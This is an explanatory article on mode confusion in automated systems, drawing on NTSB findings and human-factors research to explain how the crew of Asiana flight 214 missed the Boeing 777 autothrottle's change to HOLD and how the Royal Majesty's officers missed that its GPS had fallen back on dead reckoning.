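# Mode confusion in the Asiana 214 and Royal Majesty accidents

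## What is mode confusion, and how does it delay a takeover?

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode of an automated system is active, or about what the active mode does. People who believe a machine is doing a job have little reason to do it themselves, and may find out late that nobody was doing it. This happened to the pilots of Asiana Flight 214 in 2013 and to the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both accidents.

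On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, was on approach to San Francisco in good visibility. The pilot flying (the pilot at the controls) thought the autothrottle was working, according to his account as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Crash landing at San Francisco International*. An autothrottle moves the thrust levers, and in some modes it maintains a selected airspeed. This one had changed to HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed. The airplane lost speed, sank below its approach path and struck the seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured, according to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

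On June 10, 1995, the Royal Majesty was nearing Boston from Bermuda with 1,509 people aboard. Its GPS receiver had been working by dead reckoning for over 33 hours, estimating position from a known start, a heading and a speed, with no new measurement from outside. The officers believed that the receiver was measuring the ship's position and that the ship was on its planned track. At about 22:25 the ship ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island and 17 from where the officers thought they were. The accident injured no one. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

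### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a state of a machine that determines what it controls and how it responds to a given input. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) uses a universal remote control as an example for pilots. Someone presses the power button to turn on the DVD player, but the television turns off because the remote is in TV mode. Pressing the button is a mode error, which is an action, or a failure to act, that would be right in the mode the person believes is active. The mistaken belief that the remote is in DVD mode is mode confusion, and it would have no effect if nobody used the remote.

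If the remote drops back to TV mode after a minute without use, that is an indirect mode change, one that a condition or some other action triggers without the operator selecting it as such. Indirect changes make confusion much easier because a person can correctly remember the mode they last chose and still be wrong about the current one.

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats a mode error as a joint breakdown between user and machine rather than as carelessness. The user has lost track of the machine's configuration, and the same input has different effects in different configurations. Aviation Today noted that some people, including pilots, have given up universal remotes and gone back to a separate remote for each device. They put up with the clutter because a remote with only one mode cannot produce the error.

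### From text editors to cockpits

The term "mode error" comes from early computer text editors, which had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a person who tried to insert the word "edit" while the system was in command mode would destroy the entire manuscript and be unable to undo the damage. Donald Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, gives this example in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981). He sorted roughly 1,000 incidents in which people had done something they did not intend, 200 of them from his own collection, by where the fault lay.

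Many of the slips Norman describes are failures to carry out a sound plan, as when a person falls into a habit or skips a step. But he classed mode errors as faults in forming the intention, because the person misreads the situation and then does everything else properly. He also saw the problem outside word processing, in devices such as aircraft autopilots and digital wristwatches, whose displays or buttons change meaning with the mode.

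According to Norman, people catch their own slips by noticing a discrepancy between what they expected and what happened, but some slips produce no discrepancy for quite a while. One person poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it, and noticed only when she wanted to pour the coffee. Norman observed that failures to act are even harder to detect than wrong actions. This applies to both accidents, where the mistake was largely to carry on as before.

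In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Nadine Sarter and David Woods, researchers at Ohio State University, argued that the original idea was too narrow for a modern cockpit. Unlike a text editor, which acts only on its user's commands, an airliner's flight management system can change modes when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. The same button can also engage different modes depending on the state of the system. Pilots therefore have to track and anticipate what the automation does, an ability Sarter and Woods called "mode awareness". Earlier work had studied wrong actions, and they added failures to intervene. Because these systems run long sequences unaided, a wrong setting may have no visible effect until much later.

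Sarter and Woods's main example is a crash at Bangalore in 1990. On their account, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had previously entered. Because the aircraft was inside that band, the selection engaged OPEN DESCENT, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft keeps its speed by lowering its nose. The descent was far too steep. The crew worked out what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods partly infer what the pilot believed. He probably expected no mode change, and so may not have looked closely at the mode indications. Even so, an unnoticed mode change followed by an approach with the engines at idle is very close to what happened to Asiana 214 at San Francisco 23 years later.

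Earl Wiener, who studied automated cockpits in the 1980s, often said that pilots in them mostly ask what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question, which became the title of their paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* These questions are signs of what researchers call an automation surprise, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they did expect. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about the automation's mode, and an automation surprise is the moment when events contradict that belief, although writers in the field have often used the two terms for much the same problems. The crew of the Royal Majesty held a mistaken belief of this kind for more than a day without a surprise.

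Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that crews generally discover their misunderstanding when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, rather than from the displays that show the state of the automation. By then there may be too little time to recover. They paraphrased one pilot as saying, "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." They based their conclusion on simulator sessions, surveys, incident reports and accident investigations, but worded it as a general impression ("it seems") and gave no rate. They also stressed that most such breakdowns have no significant consequences.

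### Not knowing the mode, and not knowing what it does

Someone using the universal remote may not know which mode it is in. Or they may know it is in DVD mode but not know that the volume keys on this model still control the television. Both are mode confusion, but a larger label on the remote would help only in the first case. In the second, the person has read the label correctly but is wrong about what DVD mode does.

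Sarter and Woods similarly divided the causes into opaque indications of what the automation is doing and faulty mental models, meaning wrong or incomplete ideas of how it works. In practice the two causes overlap. If their reading of Bangalore is right, the pilot did not know which mode was active because he did not realize his input would change it, so he had no particular reason to check.

The Royal Majesty's officers simply did not know the active mode, because they were unaware that their receiver had stopped measuring position. Flight 214 is harder to classify. The cockpit crew included the pilot flying, an observer and the pilot monitoring, who checks and supports the pilot flying and on this flight was also the instructor and pilot in command. The NTSB found that none of them noted the autothrottle's change to HOLD. It also found that inadequate descriptions of the system's complexities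 in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training contributed to the accident, which suggests that the crew also misunderstood what the autothrottle would do.

Discussions of both accidents often bring up automation complacency and automation bias, neither of which requires a mistake about modes. Automation complacency means checking a system too little when it seems to be doing well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, traced it to situations in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias means favoring the machine's indication over other evidence. The same review found it in both novices and experts, and found that training and instructions could not prevent it. An officer who knows what a receiver is doing may still check it too seldom, and frequent checks don't help a pilot who misreads what he sees.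 The NTSB drew on these ideas as well as mode confusion in its explanations, citing "automation reliance" on flight 214 and the watch officers' "overreliance" on automated features aboard the Royal Majesty.

### Handback and takeover

Handback is the point at which automation stops performing a function and leaves it to a person, with or without an alert. Takeover is the point at which a person starts to control the function that the automation is no longer performing properly. When an autopilot disconnects with a warning tone, takeover can follow handback by about a second. If there is no alert, or nobody notices it, the gap lasts until someone discovers the handback. Mode confusion lengthens this gap because the person is not looking for a lapse in the automation.

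In both accidents the equipment signaled the handback only weakly, and neither crew registered it. The 777 showed the word HOLD among the mode indications on the pilots' main displays. The ship's receiver gave a brief audible alarm and then showed "DR", for dead reckoning, on its screen. Most of what the two crews could see still seemed normal. As flight 214 came down through 500 feet, its airspeed had just reached the proper 137 knots, and the guidance lights beside the runway would have shown it slightly above the desired path. The Flight Safety Foundation described these indications as deceptive. The airspeed was correct only momentarily, because it was still falling. Two signs of trouble were available at the same moment: the thrust levers were at idle, and the airplane was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when about 700 would have kept it on the path.

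Aboard the Royal Majesty, the autopilot kept steering to its programmed track. When the master visited the bridge less than two hours before the grounding, the GPS and the radar's map display showed the ship within 200 meters of that track. The autopilot was steering correctly, but the GPS had stopped measuring the ship's actual position, so the autopilot accurately held the ship to a line in the wrong place.

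Both accidents can be traced through the same steps: the function lapses, signs of the lapse appear, someone understands them, someone acts, and the action either has time to work or does not.

Delay can occur at any of these points, and may involve different people at each. On the Royal Majesty, a lookout reported a yellow light off the port side at about 20:30, and shortly afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. According to the lookouts, the second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing further. Nobody told the master about the lights, and the three people who knew of them had not changed their beliefs about the ship's position.

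The NTSB found that the crew of flight 214 became aware at about 200 feet that the airplane was low and slow, but did not begin a go-around (adding power and climbing away) until it was below 100 feet. According to the NTSB's presentation on the accident, the pilot monitoring said "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, then added thrust. He did not need to know that the autothrottle was in HOLD to do that. To take over, a pilot must notice that the speed is wrong, but can work out why afterward.

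Woods and Sarter use the term "going sour" for accidents like these, in which a minor, recoverable event grows into a disaster through a series of missed chances. They warn that reviewers who already know the outcome find those chances easy to spot. They also argue that the work of following automation increases when the pace is highest and people have the least attention to spare. This fits flight 214, whose crew was trying to lose excess height in the last few miles, but it fits the Royal Majesty poorly, because her officers had light seas, good visibility and hours in which to check.

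A takeover can prevent an accident only if the time remaining exceeds the time the recovery needs. The Royal Majesty was traveling at 14.1 knots at noon that day, covering a nautical mile in a little over four minutes, so a correction at any time that afternoon would have come soon enough. On flight 214, the time available for recovery ran out within seconds. The NTSB concluded that below 100 feet the airplane no longer had the performance to complete a go-around.

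## How did the Boeing 777's autothrottle stop controlling speed?

If an airplane stays on the same path, more thrust makes it faster and less thrust makes it slower. If the thrust stays the same, lowering the nose makes it faster and raising the nose makes it slower. With the engines at idle, drag takes energy from the airplane, and the angle of the nose determines how much of that loss comes from height and how much from speed. A pilot at idle can therefore choose a speed or a path but not both, because choosing one determines what happens to the other.

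On the Boeing 777, either the autopilot or the autothrottle can control speed. *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* (Albright, 2020) reproduces the description of this system from the NTSB's final report. The autopilot controls speed by pitching the nose up or down with the elevator, a surface on the tail. This is informally called "speed-on-elevator", and control by the autothrottle is called "speed-on-throttle". The autothrottle has five modes but controls speed in only one, SPD.

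Pilots choose the autopilot's pitch mode on the mode control panel, where they also set a target speed and altitude. Changing the pitch mode can change the autothrottle's mode, so that one system controls speed while the other controls the climb or descent. In vertical speed mode, the pilot enters a rate, such as a descent of 1,000 feet per minute, and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold it. The autothrottle, in speed (SPD) mode, adjusts thrust to hold the target speed.

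Flight level change speed mode (FLCH SPD) takes the airplane to a selected altitude, using climb thrust if that altitude is above the airplane and idle thrust if it is below. The autopilot, rather than the autothrottle, holds the selected speed by pitching the nose up or down. The pilot does not choose the rate of descent, which depends on idle thrust and the selected speed and is usually high.

| Modes | Pitch | Thrust | Who or what controls airspeed |
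|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed with SPD | Autopilot holds the selected rate of climb or descent | Autothrottle moves the levers to hold the selected speed | The autothrottle, by thrust |
| FLCH SPD, autopilot on | Autopilot holds the selected speed | Autothrottle sets thrust to climb or descend; in a descent it goes to idle and then to HOLD | The autopilot, by pitch |
| HOLD, autopilot off | Pilot | Levers stay where they are until the pilot moves them | The pilot |

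### What HOLD is for

In HOLD, the autothrottle cuts power to the motors that drive the thrust levers. The levers stay where they are, and the pilot can move them freely. Roger Cox, the NTSB's operational factors investigator for the Asiana accident, gives Boeing's reason for the mode in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* (2014). In older models, he writes, a pilot who wanted to adjust the thrust for a moment had to disengage the autothrottle. With HOLD, the pilot can move the levers without disengaging it. According to AIN's *Asiana 214* (2014), a report on the NTSB's hearing, Cox said there that Boeing had used the same autothrottle logic on all its widebodies since the 767 in the early 1980s.

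During an FLCH descent, HOLD engages when the levers reach the idle stop or when the pilot overrides them by hand. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member at the time, adds in an article for Informa Markets that the levers must be at the stop for two seconds. During an FLCH climb, HOLD engages only when the pilot overrides the levers. In either case, HOLD replaces THR on the flight mode annunciator, the part of each pilot's main display that names the active modes, and a green box surrounds it for 10 seconds.

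In HOLD mode, the autothrottle's motors are off, but a pilot could easily take the name to mean that the autothrottle is holding the speed. Uplinker (2024), in *777 THR mode logic*, a post on a pilots' forum, points out that the 777 also has buttons to hold a heading and an altitude, and that in both cases the automation actively maintains the value. Nobody on flight 214 reported reading HOLD as holding the speed.

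In an ordinary descent, HOLD is routine and harmless. The thrust levers are already at idle, where they need to be, and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. When the airplane reaches the selected altitude, the autothrottle leaves HOLD automatically.

During Flight 214's descent, the pilot flying announced 6,000 feet and "flight level change" at 11:19:33, according to the cockpit voice recorder transcript in *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation* (Gregor, 2013). Eight seconds later the pilot monitoring read out "hold flight level change speed", and the pilot flying answered "check". At 11:21:49, descending through 6,300 feet, the airplane was still in FLCH SPD and HOLD, at 211 knots with 210 selected. If the speed had dropped, the autopilot would have lowered the nose.

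In HOLD, the autothrottle does not move the thrust levers, whether the autopilot is on or off. With the autopilot off, nothing automatic responds to a falling speed. A pilot who sees HOLD on the display therefore also needs to know whether the autopilot is flying to tell whether he has to control speed himself.

### From the final course to 5 miles

The runway's instrument landing system normally gives pilots two radio beams, a localizer for left and right and a glideslope for up and down. The glideslope was out of service that day. In his briefing at 10:42, the pilot flying said he would follow the localizer and, once the autopilot had captured it, manage the descent with vertical speed mode. He also said he would set 3,000 feet as the missed approach altitude.

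The autopilot captured the localizer at 11:22:52, about 15.4 nautical miles from the runway and at 5,300 feet, according to the NTSB timeline that Albright reproduces. The NTSB's analysis in the same report puts the interception at 14.1 miles and 4,800 feet, where the timeline places the airplane 25 seconds later. The difference matters little because at both points the airplane was slightly above the desired 3° path and well placed for a straight-in approach.

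At 11:23:17 the controller told the crew to slow to 180 knots and keep that speed until 5 miles from the airport. The pilot flying selected 180. He had briefed a change to vertical speed mode but had not yet made it, so the airplane was still in FLCH SPD, with the autopilot controlling speed by pitch and the thrust levers fixed in HOLD. The autopilot could lose the extra 35 knots only by raising the nose. When it did, the rate of descent fell from about 900 feet per minute to about 300, and the airplane began to drift above the path.

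The speedbrakes, panels on the wings that add drag, would have let the airplane slow down and descend at the same time, but the pilot flying did not use them. Lacagnina (2014) notes in *Mismanaged Descent* that the pilots' navigation displays would have shown the drift graphically.

The pilot flying selected vertical speed mode at 11:23:57, and the autothrottle changed from HOLD to SPD, so thrust was controlling speed again. But he chose a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute, which the NTSB judged too low to stay on the descent path, let alone regain it. Nearly a minute later, when he called for the landing gear, the pilot monitoring remarked that they seemed a little high. The pilot flying asked, "Do you mean it's too high?" and increased the rate to 1,500. This was bringing the airplane back toward the path, but after 27 seconds he returned the rate to 1,000, with the airplane 6.3 miles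 out and still about 500 feet too high.

The speed restriction made all of this harder because the crew could not slow down early and then descend without rushing, but they could still have added drag with the flaps. Flaps extend from the wings to let an airplane fly more slowly, and larger settings also add considerable drag. AeroSafety World reported that William Bramble, the NTSB's human performance investigator, told a safety conference that the crew could have selected flaps 20 more than 11 miles from the runway. The pilot flying called for flaps 20 only after the 5-mile point.

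At 5 miles, the airplane was at 2,085 feet and 174 knots, about 400 feet too high. Test pilots from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration later flew the rest of the approach in a simulator from that height and speed. They had trouble stabilizing the airplane by 500 feet, as Asiana required, and could not do it without exceeding the airline's maximum descent rates. When they started on the correct path, at 1,650 feet and the same speed, they succeeded consistently. The sensible course at 5 miles would therefore have been to abandon the approach. The excess height did not involve a misunderstanding of HOLD, but it explains why the pilot flying looked for a faster way down.

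### The selected altitude

At about the time the airplane passed the final approach fix, 5.4 miles out, the pilot flying set 3,000 feet on the mode control panel, as he had briefed. This was a normal preparation that gave the autopilot the right altitude to climb to if the crew abandoned the landing.

The selected altitude had no visible effect while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, and the airplane kept descending away from it at about 1,000 feet per minute for some 40 seconds. FLCH SPD, however, takes the airplane toward the selected altitude, whether that means climbing or descending. Earlier in the descent, the selected altitude had always been below the airplane, so FLCH SPD had always made the airplane descend.

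Meanwhile the pilot flying called for flaps 20 and, within seconds, flaps 30, the landing setting. The airplane was flying at about 174 knots, above the 170-knot limit for flaps 30, so the pilot monitoring waited for it to slow down.

### Seven seconds

At 11:26:25.7 the autopilot changed to FLCH SPD. The airplane was at about 1,550 feet and 172 knots, but the selected altitude was 3,000 feet and the selected speed was 152 knots, so the autopilot raised the nose to slow down. The autothrottle changed from SPD to THR, the mode in which it sets thrust for a climb or descent, and began moving the levers forward to climb. The pilot flying had wanted less thrust and a steeper descent.

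The pilot probably selected FLCH SPD to descend, but this is the investigators' inference. The flight data show the mode change, but he told investigators only that he had considered pressing the button and could not recall whether he had. According to Bramble in AeroSafety World, the pilot expected FLCH SPD to cut the thrust and had apparently forgotten that he had set the altitude to 3,000 feet less than a minute before. AIN reported from the hearing that FLCH SPD is not a recommended mode on final approach.

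About three seconds after the mode change, the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot, and at the same moment the pilot monitoring moved the flap lever to 30. The pilot flying then pulled the thrust levers back against the autothrottle and pushed the nose down. At 11:26:33 the levers reached idle and the autothrottle changed to HOLD. Because the selected altitude was above the airplane, this was technically an FLCH climb, so his manual override triggered HOLD, not the levers reaching the idle stop.

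The airplane lost automatic speed control in stages, though people usually date the loss to the autothrottle's change to HOLD. The autothrottle stopped controlling speed when its mode changed from SPD to THR. This was by design, because the autopilot had just started controlling speed with pitch. Three seconds later the pilot disconnected the autopilot. THR only sets thrust to climb or descend, so neither system now controlled speed, leaving it to the pilot. Four seconds after that, the autothrottle changed to HOLD, which prolonged the loss because the thrust levers would no longer move on their own.

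Both of the autothrottle's changes were indirect mode changes, because the pilot flying selected a pitch mode and moved some levers but never selected an autothrottle mode. Disconnecting the autopilot half a minute earlier would have been harmless. The 777's autothrottle can work while a pilot flies by hand, and in vertical speed mode with SPD it would have kept holding the speed.

The pilot's actions also produced roughly the state he had wanted, with idle thrust and a descending airplane. If the selected altitude had been 1,000 feet, for example, FLCH SPD would have brought the levers to idle and the autothrottle to HOLD by itself, and with the autopilot still on, the speed would have been safe. The mode names on the displays could hardly have helped him distinguish that situation from the one he was in. Just before he chose vertical speed mode at 11:23:57, the active modes were HOLD for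 thrust, LOC (the localizer) for direction and FLCH SPD for pitch. After 11:26:33 the same three modes were active, but now he was flying by hand.

According to the NTSB, all three pilots missed the change partly because the pilot flying did not announce FLCH SPD and the pilot monitoring was busy with the flaps.

### The flight directors

The NTSB report lists several ways HOLD could have ended. It usually ends when the airplane reaches the selected altitude, but the selected altitude was 3,000 feet and the airplane was descending. A pilot could also have chosen a new pitch mode or autothrottle mode, turned off the switches that arm the autothrottle, or pushed the thrust past its limit. The crew had no reason to do any of these if they believed the autothrottle was working. HOLD would also have ended if the autopilot and both flight directors had all been off at once, and the crew came within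 one switch of doing that by chance.

A flight director puts guidance bars on a pilot's main display to show where to point the nose. It shares its modes with the autopilot, and when a pilot disconnects the autopilot, the guidance continues in whatever mode was active. So although Flight 214's autopilot was off, FLCH SPD was still the active pitch mode, now only as guidance for the pilots. As long as either flight director stayed on, FLCH SPD stayed active and the autothrottle stayed in HOLD. If the pilots had turned both off, the system would have cleared its modes and put the autothrottle back in SPD.

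Asiana's pilots had an informal practice for visual approaches that would have done this. They would turn both flight directors off, then turn the pilot monitoring's back on. The pilot flying called "flight director off" at 11:26:40, and the pilot monitoring replied "okay". Three seconds later the pilot flying's switch went off. Both pilots told investigators that the pilot monitoring had followed the practice, but the flight data show that the pilot monitoring's switch stayed on for the rest of the recording.

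AIN places the call to switch off the flight directors before the autothrottle went into HOLD, but the recorded times place it about seven seconds after. The order matters because switching both flight directors off beforehand would have reset the autothrottle too early to undo the change to HOLD.

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) states that if the step had not been missed and both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have gone to speed mode and maintained 137 knots. The pilot flying had set that speed a few seconds earlier, when the airplane was still flying at about 165 knots. The levers would presumably have stayed at idle until the airplane slowed to about 137 knots and then moved forward, so the crew would have seen no difference at first.

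If switching both flight directors off and on again had saved the flight, that would have been luck more than a safeguard. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation to its board, the 777's manuals did not mention this step, so pilots could not have learned from them that it affected the autothrottle.

### The wake-up function

The 777 also had a feature to add thrust if the airplane got too slow while no one was attending to it. If the airspeed stays below a threshold for one second, the autothrottle engages by itself and adds power. Cox writes that this would have brought flight 214's speed back to 137 knots.

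He gives the threshold at flaps 30 as 8 knots below the reference landing speed, and attributes the figure to Boeing. The reference speed was 132 knots, so the function would have engaged below 124. The manual wording that Uplinker quotes, apparently from the NTSB report, says the autothrottle activates at a speed "near stick shaker activation" and gives no number. The stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

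The NTSB's findings indirectly support Cox's figure. According to one finding, which Sumwalt quotes in Informa Markets, the function would likely have added power about 20 seconds before impact if it had been available. The recorded airspeed was about 130 knots 26 seconds before impact and 122 knots 19 seconds before. If it fell evenly in between, it passed 124 knots about 21 seconds before impact, and a one-second delay brings that to 20. This is a consistency check, not confirmation from Boeing, but a threshold several knots higher or lower would fit less well.

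The function did not work in HOLD. Sumwalt, who pressed for a redesign that Boeing later made, describes the result as a paradox. The autothrottle would still wake up when the airplane got slow if a pilot had disconnected it with the switch on the levers, but not if he had left it connected and it was in HOLD. The quoted manual wording suggests why, because it describes the protection as available when the autothrottle is "armed and not activated". The logic still treated an autothrottle in HOLD as active, even though its motors were off, so there was nothing for the function to engage.

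Investigators and the manual also describe the exception differently. Cox and Sumwalt both say wake-up was unavailable in HOLD. The manual wording in Uplinker's post excludes wake-up when the pitch mode is FLCH or the takeoff and go-around mode, when the airplane is below 400 feet on takeoff, and when it is below 100 feet on approach. It mentions HOLD only in a note about another descent mode. A pilot would have had to connect the exclusion of FLCH with an autothrottle that had gone to HOLD, possibly after he had stopped thinking he was in FLCH.

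The two descriptions are equivalent for flight 214, because the autothrottle was in HOLD and FLCH SPD was still the active pitch mode. FLCH SPD stayed active because the pilot monitoring's flight director was on. This kept the autothrottle from changing to SPD mode and prevented the wake-up function from activating.

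## How did the Royal Majesty come to steer by dead reckoning without an alarm?

On flight 214, the mode that stopped the autothrottle from controlling speed also disabled the protection against low speed. The Royal Majesty had a similar weakness. The ship's autopilot compared the GPS receiver's position with its own estimate and was designed to sound a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 meters. But the comparison became useless when the receiver lost the satellite signal, and the alarm did not sound while the ship drifted 17 nautical miles off track.

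### Measured and estimated positions

A GPS receiver calculates its position from its distances to three or more satellites. The satellites broadcast timed signals, and the receiver converts each signal's travel time into a distance. When fully working, the Royal Majesty's receiver was accurate to within 100 meters.

Loran-C also measured position, using radio stations on land. The receiver measured the differences in arrival time between signals from several stations. Each difference put the ship somewhere along a line, and its position was where the lines crossed. Near Bermuda the lines crossed at shallow angles, so a small timing error could move the crossing point a long way, but off the US coast they crossed at steeper angles. The ship's navigator told investigators that he expected Loran-C and GPS to agree to within half a mile to a mile near Bermuda, and to within about 500 meters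 near the United States.

Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed, which on a modern ship come from a gyrocompass and a speed log. The estimate leaves out any sideways movement caused by wind or current. Each estimated position is the starting point for the next, so the error accumulates. After 30 hours a dead-reckoned position can be miles off, whereas the error of a working GPS receiver does not build up over time.

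The ship's autopilot was part of the NACOS 25, a navigation system made by STN Atlas. In its navigation (NAV) mode, it followed a programmed track and corrected for wind and current. Asaf Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, a book chapter on the accident, compares this to driving in a crosswind, where the driver learns to steer slightly into the wind to stay in the lane. The autopilot needed measured positions to make these corrections. If they showed the ship to one side of the track, it turned the ship a degree or so the other way.

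The NACOS 25 also had a COURSE mode, which followed a selected course instead of a track. According to the NTSB, it corrected for drift in that mode using the sideways speed from the log, which did not require a position receiver. In NAV mode, the correction depended on the positions it received.

Both the GPS and the Loran-C receiver sent positions to the NACOS 25, which used only one at a time. The officers chose which one, and had normally chosen GPS throughout the ship's three years in service.

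### Why a GPS receiver had a dead-reckoning mode

Raytheon designed the ship's receiver, the RAYSTAR 920, in the mid to late 1980s. GPS was not yet fully operational, so receivers could be without a usable signal at times, and navigators still commonly used dead reckoning. During these gaps, the RAYSTAR 920 could take positions from another receiver, such as a Loran-C set, or do its own dead reckoning if the owner added an interface box that supplied the ship's heading and speed.

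Majesty Cruise Line, which owned the ship, set the receiver to fall back on dead reckoning. STN Atlas later said it had understood during the ship's construction that Loran-C would back up the GPS, and that nobody had mentioned dead reckoning. If the receiver had fallen back on Loran-C, the autopilot would still have received measured positions, though less accurate ones.

### The antenna cable

After the accident, representatives of the cruise line and the Coast Guard found that the GPS antenna's cable had separated from the antenna. The company had moved the antenna from the radar mast to the roof of the bridge in February 1995 because the ship's structure could block its view of the satellites when it was on the mast. When that happened, the calculated position jumped about, which the crew called "chopping". The crew complained of chopping much less after the move.

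The cable ran across the open roof, unfastened, where employees sometimes walked. It had been painted over at least twice. The NTSB could not establish whether someone had tripped over the cable or damaged it during maintenance, or whether it had failed without anyone's involvement. Degani describes the loose cable slapping the deck in the wind as the connection came apart, but this goes beyond the NTSB's evidence.

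In July 1995, investigators tested the receiver and antenna at Raytheon, and both worked as designed. A break in either of the cable's two conductors put the receiver into dead reckoning within two or three seconds. But the receiver worked normally with only one to three strands of the outer conductor, the shield, connected. This means a connection held by a few strands could fail, recover and fail again, and the ship's records suggest this happened.

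### Dating the failure

The records came from the bell log, an automatic logger at the back of the bridge. It recorded engine and propeller settings along with the ship's course and speed, which it took from the GPS receiver. The NTSB compared its entries with the ship's other records:

| Time on June 9 | Course and speed in the bell log | What the ship was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:52 | Changing courses, with speeds of up to 22.3 knots | Leaving port |
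| From 12:52:02 | 197° or 000°, at 12.7 knots | Steering 333°, according to a separate course recorder |
| From about 13:09:06 | 336°, at 21.3 knots | Steering about 336° |
| From 13:11:46 | 197° or 000°, at 12.7 knots | Steering about 336° until the grounding |

The first interruption lasted 17 minutes. Satellite positions then returned for less than three minutes before the lasting loss at about 13:12. In the Raytheon tests, the receiver's dead reckoning started from its last satellite position, so the brief recovery would have given it a new, accurate starting point. The error that put the ship aground began to build up after that recovery ended. The bell log kept repeating the same false courses and speed until after the ship reached Boston on June 12.

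The NTSB faulted the crew for missing the ship's navigation error for "more than 34 hours". That figure starts from the ship's departure at about noon, when the receiver was still working. The ship grounded 33 hours and 33 minutes after the first interruption, and 33 hours and 13 minutes after the lasting loss.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter to shipping organizations two months after the accident, says the autopilot was in NAV mode for "more than 32 hours", counted from 14:00 on June 9. The navigator's testimony suggests an earlier start. He said he set NAV mode shortly after departure, before the harbor pilot left at about 12:30. If 14:00 is right, the receiver had already been in dead reckoning for 48 minutes when NAV mode was set, so the autopilot never followed the track by satellite positions on this voyage.

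The navigator also compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at about 12:30 and found them within about a mile of each other. This was a sound check, but the first interruption of the GPS signal came roughly 20 minutes later.

### Four outputs

Nobody selected dead reckoning that afternoon. The receiver went into it when it lost the satellites, which makes this an indirect mode change. It then produced four outputs:

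- a series of chirps, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm and lasting one second in all;
- the letters "SOL" and "DR", which stayed on its small screen, with SOL (short for "solution") meaning that it had no valid satellite position;
- a change from "valid" to "invalid" in the status bits, a part of the data it sent to other equipment;
- the closing of an electronic switch, to which an installer could connect an external alarm or a flashing light.

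The receiver was behind a wall, about 15 feet from the console where the officers kept watch, so they could not easily have noticed its chirps or the letters on its display from there. The installer had connected nothing to its switch for an external alarm. The NTSB concluded that such an alarm, or a chirp that continued until someone silenced it, would have alerted the officers shortly after the ship left Bermuda. The status bits were the only warning that reached the autopilot.

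### The data the autopilot did not check

The receiver and the autopilot exchanged data under NMEA 0183, a National Marine Electronics Association standard meant to let equipment from different manufacturers work together. Each message, called a sentence, includes a code for the type of device that sent it. GP means a GPS receiver, and II means an integrated instrument, which may draw on several sources.

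An integrated instrument could also send a SYS sentence naming the system it was using. The standard had SYS codes for GPS, Loran and three other radio systems (Omega, Transit and Decca), but none for dead reckoning. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the association, the standard had not allowed for a receiver that used dead reckoning as one of its modes. The RAYSTAR 920 offered other fallbacks that had codes, but the cruise line had chosen dead reckoning.

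Raytheon therefore made the receiver send the GP code in both modes. In dead reckoning it would set the status bits to invalid, and Raytheon assumed that any device using the positions would check them. In Degani's simplified version of the messages, each one sent before the cable failed had the device's name, the time, the latitude, the longitude and the word "valid". Afterward the format was the same, but the last word was "invalid".

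The NACOS 25 did not check the status bits. STN Atlas expected that anything marked GP would be a satellite position, and that a GPS receiver without one would show it in some other way. The company described to the NTSB how its system would have responded in each case:

| What the receiver sends after losing the satellites | What the NACOS 25 does |
|---|---|
| Sentences with the position left blank | Switches to its own dead reckoning and highlights this on all its displays |
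| No data at all | The same |
| A separate proprietary sentence marking the position as invalid | The same |
| The same latitude and longitude over and over | Sounds the position-fix alarm |
| Changing positions, with the status bits set to invalid | Carries on as before |

The last row is what happened on the Royal Majesty.

The Raytheon tests show that a small difference in the fault or the installation could have revealed the failure. If the cable's two conductors had touched instead of one breaking, the receiver would have stopped sending data, and the NACOS 25 would have displayed the loss. If the receiver had not been connected to the gyrocompass and speed log, it would have repeated its last position, which STN Atlas said would set off the alarm. The optional interface box kept the positions changing plausibly, which removed the signs of failure that STN Atlas had counted on. The Northstar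 receiver fitted after the accident had no dead-reckoning mode and left the position blank when it lost the satellites.

STN Atlas's expectation had some basis. In version 1.5 of the standard, which Raytheon's receiver used, most sentences had no place for status bits, and blank fields usually marked missing data. The NACOS 25 was also an older design, programmed to read a position sentence from version 1.1, and the unit on the Royal Majesty had been in storage from 1988 until the shipyard installed it in 1992.

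The NTSB nevertheless concluded that STN Atlas should have designed the system to read the status bits, because the company was able to do so and claimed compatibility with the standard. The NTSB also thought Raytheon's receiver should have identified itself as an integrated instrument, but acknowledged that the standard had no SYS code for dead reckoning.

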